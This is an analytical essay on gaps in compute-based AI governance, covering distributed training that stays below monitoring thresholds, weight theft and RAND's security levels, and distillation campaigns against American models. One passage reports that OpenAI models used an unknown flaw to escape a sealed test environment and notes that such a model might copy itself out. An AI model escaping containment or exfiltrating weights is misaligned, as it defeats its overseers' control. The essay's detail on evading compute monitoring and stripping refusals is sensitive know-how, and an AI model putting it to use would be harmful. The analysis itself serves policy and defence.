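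3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, compresses the result and sends it out.
4. The sites average these movements, apply the average to the shared model and start again.

For a model with 160 billion parameters, the changes to the parameters total 640 GB at 4 bytes each, which would take 14 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Compressing them 150-fold, close to what one project has achieved, reduces this to about six minutes. If the sites share results only every 19 steps, even these shorter transfers are infrequent. A later version of the method sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the chips are seldom idle. Other experiments have mixed different types of chip in one run without making the model worse.

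Covenant-72B was the largest published training run of this kind when Rahman wrote in May 2026. It trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on computers that volunteers connected over the internet. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, and the model matched Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B after training on far fewer tokens.

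Rahman then asks how far a well-funded developer could go under the strictest proposed rules. In his simulator, each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, and the sites communicate at 100 megabits per second. The developer has about two years. A training run can usefully last only until a later one, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. At today's pace of progress, that happens after four and a half months, so a treaty that slowed progress would give evaders more time.

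The simulator reduces the FLOP performed to a smaller, useful amount:

- useful compute = FLOP performed × η × χ

The factor η (eta) covers the losses from spreading out the work. Compression loses about 1% and infrequent communication 2 to 10%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have learned different things, which can leave as little as 15% of the compute effective. The factor χ (chi) covers the loss from training a model of the wrong size. For any amount of training compute, the best balance is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla optimum after the 2022 DeepMind model that demonstrated it. Small sites cannot hold a large model, so the developer has to "overtrain" a smaller one on more than the optimal number of tokens.

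The table shows the cheapest networks Rahman found for four targets. The 10^26 threshold comes from SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for large developers.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | FLOP after losses from distribution | FLOP after losses from overtraining too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty (10^24) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act (10^25) | 34 | $31 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
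| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | $441 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| SB 53 (10^26) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can cross every existing or proposed threshold on hardware too small for any proposed monitoring rule. This is convincing for the lower thresholds. Two sites and $1.6 million are enough to break MIRI's ban, with almost no loss from overtraining. Covenant-72B has already reached roughly half that scale.

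Rahman also claims that the models could be as capable as today's frontier models, which is harder to accept. The $3.8 billion network of 75,000 H100s would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data center, roughly the estimated training compute of GPT-4. In a single data center, the same chips could perform more than 10^27 FLOP in two years. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the network would also have to process over 200 trillion tokens, and Rahman acknowledges that even tens of trillions of unique tokens are more than anyone has yet gathered from the open web. Better algorithms and later fine-tuning could make up some of the difference. The simulator's main assumptions also come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 sites, so its results for thousands of sites extrapolate far beyond the evidence.

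A regime that leaves inference hardware unrestricted would be much easier to evade than the treaty Rahman tested. Evaders would not have to keep each site below 16 H100s, and Rahman finds that costs rise much less steeply when sites can be larger. A company with thousands of chips in one building, bought lawfully for inference, would not need to distribute the work. The authority would have to detect that the chips were being used for training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only where operators cooperated, and that accuracy falls when a run spans several cloud providers.

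### Countermeasures to distributed training

Rahman rejects both limiting internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic. Speed limits would hurt ordinary users. Monitoring would reveal little, because a site needs less than 40 megabits per second and its operator can encrypt the traffic and disguise its pattern. He recommends tracking chips and verifying their location, inspecting suspected sites at short notice, rewarding whistleblowers, and limiting the memory of unregistered clusters.

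Whistleblower rewards fit the lighter regime best, since they don't require inference hardware to be registered. A network of hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain it, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Rahman rates such rewards as highly effective against private groups but weak against a government that hides its own training.

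The memory limit would close a gap in MIRI's treaty, which defines a cluster by processing power alone. Fifty A100s have slightly less processing power than 16 H100s but about three times as much memory, at 4,000 GB. The treaty would also leave 107 H20s unmonitored, with more than 10 TB of memory in total. Rahman would add a registration requirement for clusters with more than 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, so an unregistered cluster could have at most 13 H20s. In his simulations, this limit cuts the largest model that a site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader then needs about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run costs roughly 50% more.

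But inference also needs memory more than anything else. Two linked H200 nodes, the smallest H200 system that can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, have 2,256 GB and would need registration. Rahman considers the burden small because most workstations and single servers stay below the limit. Still, it is a real concession in a regime meant to let inference hardware spread freely, and it would grow as open-weight models get larger.

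Letting inference hardware spread freely also weakens financial investigation, another of Rahman's recommendations. He expects a private group to attract attention if it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on undeclared chips. Under the lighter regime, nobody has to declare chips bought for inference, and large AI companies routinely spend much more.

### Generated text as an ingredient of training

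Inference hardware can contribute to training without calculating gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times through ordinary inference. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers also have models write synthetic data, such as worked solutions, programs and essays, and train on the best of it. Some train on text from a competitor's model, which copies that model's existing abilities.

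The two rules of thumb for compute show how large a share of the work this can be. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6. If a developer generates k tokens for every token used in training, and the same model does both jobs, then:

- share of compute spent on generation = k ÷ (k + 3)

Generation accounts for 25% of the FLOP if the developer trains on everything the model writes (k = 1), 50% if it trains on a third of the text (k = 3), and 77% if it trains on a tenth (k = 10). Reinforcement learning can use failed attempts too, which keeps k low, whereas strict filtering of synthetic data raises it. Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP because chips often wait for memory when generating text.

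Suppose a developer uses a model with 32 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, then trains the model on the best 1 trillion. Generating the tokens takes 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 1.9 × 10^23. Ten Nvidia racks, each generating the 400,000 tokens a second that Epoch AI estimated for a model of this size, could produce all the text in a month, and the selected part would fit on one large hard drive. An authority that measured only the computation at the training site would miss more than three quarters of the total.

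Reinforcement learning needs more communication between the sites, because the machines that generate text should use fairly recent weights. Sending a 1-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter takes 11 hours at 100 megabits per second but about seven minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Rahman modelled only pre-training because he considers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning easier to distribute.

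### Ord's argument about repeated improvement

Generated text would matter most if each model could produce the material for a better one. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A model performs better when it reasons at length, or tries many answers and keeps the best, than when it answers at once. A developer can train a new model to give those better answers directly, then let the new model reason at length and repeat the process. Ord calls producing the better answers amplification and training on them distillation.

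His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017. Its neural network took a position as input and estimated which moves were good and who would win. During training, the program played against itself, running the network thousands of times to search through continuations before choosing a move. The search found better moves than the network did alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's results, which made the next search stronger.

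Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, against 3,739 for the older program. Without any search, the final network still scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Most of the improvement from search still required searching during play, but training had made a large part of it permanent.

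Language models might not improve in the same way. Ord warns that the gains could level off quickly, that each round could need a larger model, or that the engineering could take years. Go also has a clear winner, so the result of each game showed whether an attempt had succeeded. Mathematics and programming are close to Go in this respect, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. For essays or strategic advice, a developer has to rely on another model to assess the answers, and repeated training could reinforce that model's mistakes.

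If the process works, a licence for large runs could miss it. Each round might use little training compute, so officials would have to add up the compute from every round, including what was used to generate text on hardware the regime does not cover. In Forethought's essay, Ord also reads the EU's law as requiring oversight only once a company deploys a model, which would let a company go through several rounds in private. He recommends requiring developers to disclose the capabilities of their unreleased models.

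### Evidence that the process is becoming affordable

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of this process in public data on models and prices. Relative to the Chinchilla optimum, models have been shrinking by a factor of 0.58 a year, halving about every 15 months, while developers train them on more and more text. A smaller model costs more to train to a given quality but less to run, so a developer that planned to generate a lot of text would choose one. Models can shrink only so far, because one that is too small fails to learn rare and complex tasks however much text it is trained on.

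Running models has also become much cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of standard tests, and tracked the cheapest model to reach each score. The median cost fell 73-fold a year. At that rate, a set of worked solutions that costs $1 million today would cost about $14,000 in a year. The estimate is very uncertain because other ways of combining the same data give annual declines from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. The highest figure depends heavily on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was unusually expensive.

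Ruiloba Portilla calls this evidence circumstantial because it shows only that the conditions for Ord's process exist. Public data don't show whether companies train successive models on their own amplified outputs, or how much each round gains. Even without Ord's process, companies would want small, cheap models to serve their customers. The 73-fold fall also applies to a fixed level of performance, whereas Ord's process needs text better than the current model can write unaided, which remains the most expensive kind to produce.

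## The assumption that trained weights are not stolen

A frontier training run is large, slow and fairly visible, but it produces a file that anyone with access can copy in hours. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so the owner may never find out, and no authority can recall the copies. A licence gives the government power over the training run but not over a copy on somebody else's computer.

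Suppose a thief has gained access to 1 TB of weights and can send them out at 1 gigabit per second. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A file of 1,500 GB, about the size of Kimi K3's, would take 3.3 hours.

The main study of this kind of theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research institute. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, explained why the weights are an attractive target in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, not counting talent and infrastructure, while running a large model usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. A thief also escapes the provider's monitoring and can fine-tune away the model's refusals. A stolen model soon falls behind the frontier, which matters to a country competing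 for economic advantage but much less to someone who wants to do a particular harm that the model already makes possible.

The thief still needs the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it contains far less information, many more employees need to know it, and an expert might infer it from the structure of the weights. If inference hardware is sold without restrictions, the thief can buy everything else openly. Four desktop computers costing about $38,000 could hold the largest open-weight model of late 2026, and a criminal group can buy them as easily as anyone else.

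The regime therefore depends mostly on keeping the weights secure. A training licence can stop a company from making a dangerous model, but only the developer's security stops others from running it. The licence may also make theft more tempting. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes easier ways of using its models without safeguards. A cap on training would close another route, because anyone refused a licence could not lawfully build an equivalent model.

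### The comparison with enriched uranium

Like training a frontier model, enriching uranium takes a large facility, specialised machines from a few suppliers and a lot of time, so governments can find and inspect enrichment plants. But uranium, unlike trained weights, has mass, so an inspector can weigh what enters a plant, what leaves it and what remains. If the amounts don't add up, some of the material may be missing.

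The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. A thief who takes that much leaves the plant 25 kg short and has enough for about one weapon. Model weights are stored in a file, so a thief can copy them without leaving anything missing and then make any number of further copies. Recovering stolen uranium removes the danger it posed, but police who seize a stolen file of weights cannot know how many other copies exist.

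Nuclear inspectors continue to account for material after it leaves the enrichment plant, whereas a regime that licenses only training trusts developers to secure the weights afterwards. However, RAND points out that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document.

### How small risks add up

Several companies would hold licences and dangerous models, and a thief needs to succeed against only one of them. As a second illustration, suppose five companies hold such models and each has a 10% chance per year of losing its weights. If these risks are independent, then:

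- chance that nobody loses any weights in a year = 0.9^5, or about 59%
- chance of at least one loss = 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%

On average, the first loss would come after about two and a half years. To keep the combined risk at 10% a year, each company would have to cut its own risk to about 2%. Nobody has measured the real risks, and they are unlikely to be fully independent, since companies share cloud providers and software. A shared weakness would make it more likely that several companies lose their weights at once, and somewhat less likely that at least one does, though that probability would never fall below 10%.

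Nevo doubts that the head of any AI company has 50 employees who can each be trusted, with at least 98% confidence, not to steal the weights. Even at 98% each, the chance that none of the 50 would steal them is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The 98% is Nevo's assumption, but the calculation explains why some of the experts RAND interviewed want to limit full access to a few dozen people at most. Others called such a low limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

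### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights or help someone steal them. It included most of them because attackers had already used them against real systems. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing or guessing employees' credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
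- going around the main defences, for example by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software
- unusual access to data, for example by reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions
- physical entry, from planting a device to an armed break-in
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or blackmailing people

Strong protection against one category of attack does little against another. A bribed engineer can get around excellent passwords, and a company that screens its engineers carefully can still install a corrupted software update. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers linked to Russian intelligence put a backdoor into updates that 18,000 organisations installed. They then targeted more than 200 of these, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and had about 14 months of access before anyone caught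 them.

RAND divides attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and for each class defines a security level (SL) that should usually stop it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
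| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
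| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, in-house or extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

States are much harder to stop than criminals, partly because they have more zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Nevo cites a Chinese rule that requires researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A state can also reuse its tools. A way into a common program may be expensive to develop, but it costs little to use against one more company, so RAND warns against judging a system's safety by the full cost of breaking into it.

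Encryption protects weights in storage, but an ordinary processor can use them only in readable form. SL4 therefore requires confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, although it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

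The experts agreed much less about the higher levels as a whole. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore expert judgements about which measures should suffice, and no experiment has shown that a given level stops a given attacker.

AI is also changing what each class of attacker can do. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, pointed out in *Security* that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel (Thiergart, 2025). If criminals can find such flaws with a model's help, the SL3 measures of 2024 may no longer stop the attackers they were meant for.

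### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights relies on a model being much larger than its answers. Epoch AI estimated that a 72-chip rack produces 400,000 tokens a second, which at roughly 4 bytes per token is only 1.6 MB of text a second.

If the hardware limited the rack's outgoing traffic to this rate, a thief who used the entire connection would need a week to extract 1 TB, and every customer would lose service in the meantime. A thief who hid the theft in 1% of the traffic would need about two years, by which time the model would be old. Quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 4 before sending them would cut these times by three quarters.

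The limit has to apply close to the weights, because if 1,000 racks shared one limit a thousand times as high, 1% of the traffic would be enough to carry out 1 TB in 17 hours. Real systems also legitimately move large amounts of data. They produce images and video, researchers use them to compare versions of a model, and the company must copy the weights to every new data center that serves the model.

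RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to fit into normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits should work best around a service that produces only text, and worst around a research cluster where hundreds of people train and modify models.

Anthropic has adopted a version of this measure. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls on weights, including bandwidth limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a list of the only programs allowed to run. The public version omits caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the bandwidth limit is.

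### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has since examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that neither fully meets SL3.

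Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reviewers without such access could miss both defences and weaknesses, so the exact rating is uncertain. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not independently verify the report.

In its August report, Anthropic had already said that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer could stop them. The ratings also fit Thiergart's informal estimate in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If both are right, the leading companies have improved by at most about one level in a year and a half.

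Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that began that April. The company blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met their targets.

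In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment.

OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment. The incident was not a theft of weights, but a model that can break out of its environment might also copy itself out or help someone else to do so. Thiergart argues that companies should treat their own models as a new kind of insider.

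### Known leaks and suspected thefts

No one is publicly known to have broken into a leading developer and stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counts one certain leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. In March 2023, someone put the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had given approved researchers access to it. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a model with performance approaching GPT-4's had leaked. Both companies had shared the weights with outsiders, and neither leak required a sophisticated attack.

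Thieves have taken other valuable material from companies with strong security. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. In 2022, hackers stole source code from Microsoft. Research methods are even harder to protect because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes, a brief conversation can convey some of them.

In April 2026, outsiders used Anthropic's models without obtaining the weights. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could do this because the weights were still on servers it controlled, whereas no company could cut off the use of stolen weights this way.

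The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the most capable states never became public. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to use it quietly. Public accusations against Chinese developers have mostly concerned training on a model's outputs, which does not require access to its weights.

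### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

RAND gives no price for SL4 or SL5, but Anthropic's effort gives a rough idea of the labour the lower levels require. Assuming each of the 150 reassigned engineers costs $500,000 a year, three months of their work costs about $19 million. That is much less than the $70 million Heim and Koessler estimated for the chips in a single run of 10^26 FLOP. SL4 would cost considerably more because it requires special hardware and possibly changes to how companies build data centers.

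The loss of research speed is probably the greater obstacle. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow development. Thiergart adds that government methods do not transfer easily to AI companies, because security clearances take too long, many technical staff are not American citizens, and dividing research into sealed compartments would reduce productivity too much.

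SL5 also conflicts with selling access to a model. RAND would keep weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, and concludes that companies need new devices before they can serve customers at SL5. Thiergart considers it an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. If it could not, a developer could protect its most dangerous model from a top-priority state operation only by withholding it from customers.

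People have judged the importance of Anthropic's delay very differently. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A delay can set a company back against its rivals while hardly slowing the field as a whole.

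A licence could reduce this competitive penalty by requiring SL4 from every company that trains above the threshold, so that no domestic rival could gain by spending less on security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, also thinks the government should require companies to do more. Foreign developers outside the regime would still have an advantage, and no company could meet the requirement until the necessary hardware existed.

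The SL5 Task Force believes SL5, the highest security level, is attainable. In May 2025, it aimed to give American companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, but chose measures that engineers could develop without new scientific research, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

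Others doubt that companies will reach the goal in time, including a former member of Anthropic's early security team, who argues this in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The December 2026 ratings support this doubt. More than half of the task force's three years had passed, and the two best-known companies were still around SL3, two levels below the goal.

### If inference hardware were scarce

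Scarce inference hardware would make it harder for thieves to do harm with stolen weights. Suppose only one successful thief in four could obtain enough hardware to run the model. Each of the five companies could then have an 8% yearly risk of theft, instead of 2%, and the combined risk of a theft that led to a running copy would still be 10%. How much the required security could fall in practice depends on which thieves the shortage stopped.

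A shortage of inference hardware would most hinder individuals, disgruntled employees and criminal groups, who would have to buy or rent controlled machines without attracting attention. SL3 security should already stop many of them, so scarce hardware would mainly be a second defence against them if security failed. It would also reduce the harm if an insider published the weights, since most people who downloaded them could not run them.

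Hardware scarcity would matter more against a state with good hackers and few chips. North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, according to figures cited by RAND, but it cannot easily buy data-center hardware. If intermediaries sold that hardware freely, only the developer's security would prevent North Korea from stealing a model and running it. China already has large data centers and could run a stolen model even if hardware stayed scarce, so protection against a top-priority Chinese operation would still require SL5.

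Even against weaker thieves, the shortage would have to extend well beyond specialised AI chips. In early 2025, a $6,000 server with ordinary memory could run DeepSeek-R1, slowly, for one user. Limiting data-center chips would therefore do more to stop a thief from running thousands of copies than from running one. The protection would also weaken over time, because a thief who can't run the weights today can keep them until suitable hardware becomes cheaper.

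## Copying capability without the weights

A company that sells its model's answers can lose much of the value of its weights even if it keeps them secure. A rival that collects enough of those answers can train its own model to give similar ones.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper in which the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. Customers of a commercial service mostly see only text, so developers now train on the text. The newsletter's author, Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes a process that goes roughly like this:

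1. The developer assembles prompts for the skills it wants, about a million in all. Lambert considers this the hardest part today.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and records the answers. It also tries to get the reasoning, the text that a model writes before its final answer. Providers usually hide this, so the developer has to get around the service's intended behaviour.
3. It trains the student to predict the recorded text token by token. A student can pick up the teacher's habits along with its skills, which is why some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model.
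4. The student generates more answers of its own, the developer keeps the good ones for further training, and a long stage of reinforcement learning follows.

An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) shows why developers want the reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, initially solved 0.8% of GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. Training it on questions and final answers raised its score to 3.4%, while training it on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a harder test, the model reached 11% with final answers alone and between 12% and 16% with worked solutions. Its near-zero starting score on GSM8K suggests that it also had to learn how to set out an answer, so the jump on that test probably overstates how much mathematics it learned.

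Companies also distil their own models. Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models this way, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee.

### Why a compute threshold misses the student

DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the rule of thumb for training compute gives:

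- distillation run: 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9, or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

The EU's threshold is 13,000 times higher. Even the separate 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in MIRI's proposed treaty is 130 times higher. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training the same student on all of those tokens would take 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of MIRI's limit.

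The student model needs its own pre-training before distillation. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version. This is above MIRI's general limit but only a third of the EU's threshold, and distillation adds almost no compute to it.

The student also benefits from the teacher's training, which took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1. A training-compute threshold counts that compute only toward DeepSeek's total. Regulators could count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers toward the student's total, but R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating 4 billion tokens takes only 3 × 10^20 FLOP. If they instead added the teacher's whole training run, a university's tiny model would count as a frontier model after training on a few thousand answers from a frontier model.

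The answers are also cheap. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, so 4 billion tokens would cost $120,000 and 100 billion would cost $3 million.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

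| Company | Period alleged | Some of the teachers named | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | M2 |
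| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Its own models |

American companies do not offer these services in China. According to the agencies, the six companies reached them through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, the six companies' software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers in case a provider had tampered with them.

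DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the models listed as its teachers existed, so DeepSeek can only have used GPT-5 and the later Claude models for updates. The NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. But as RAND notes, DeepSeek said from the start that the figure covered only the final run.

The claim about Kimi K3 is the most disputed. The agencies allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Moonshot released K3 in July, which Lambert thinks left too little time for Fable 5 to matter as a teacher. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers distillation from Claude, probably mostly Fable, clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Moonshot could have added Fable's answers in the last weeks of training, so the agencies'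 allegation may be true even if Lambert is right that the data had little effect.

The advisory followed months of accusations. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running about 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). When American officials accused Moonshot over K3 in July, researchers objected that the officials had shown no evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). OpenAI's president would not confirm the accusation at the time, but on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's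 *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July, Beijing had itself accused American companies of training on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

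At least one American company has lawfully used a Chinese model's output to train its own. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its model Inkling on text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

### How far distillation narrows the gap

The size and sophistication of the campaigns are weak evidence for the agencies' conclusion that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. As Mowshowitz points out, Moonshot would distil even if it helped only a little, since 100 billion tokens cost only a few million dollars.

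A proper test would be to train the same large model with and without a rival's outputs. Epoch AI had to rely on less direct evidence, including the results of distilling R1 into student models of different sizes. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
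| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. Epoch AI therefore distrusts any estimate based on a single test. It also considers Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so it probably accounts for only part of that reduction. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, probably less than tenfold, and by much more for a narrow skill.

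Others think the effect is smaller. Lambert argues that it is shrinking, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance and a student model still has to go through that training itself. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and developers of open models have struggled to use the newest ones. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a rival's outputs give a model an efficient start in reasoning but doubts that losing them would slow Chinese companies much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent companies that lack the data of companies like ByteDance or Xiaomi.

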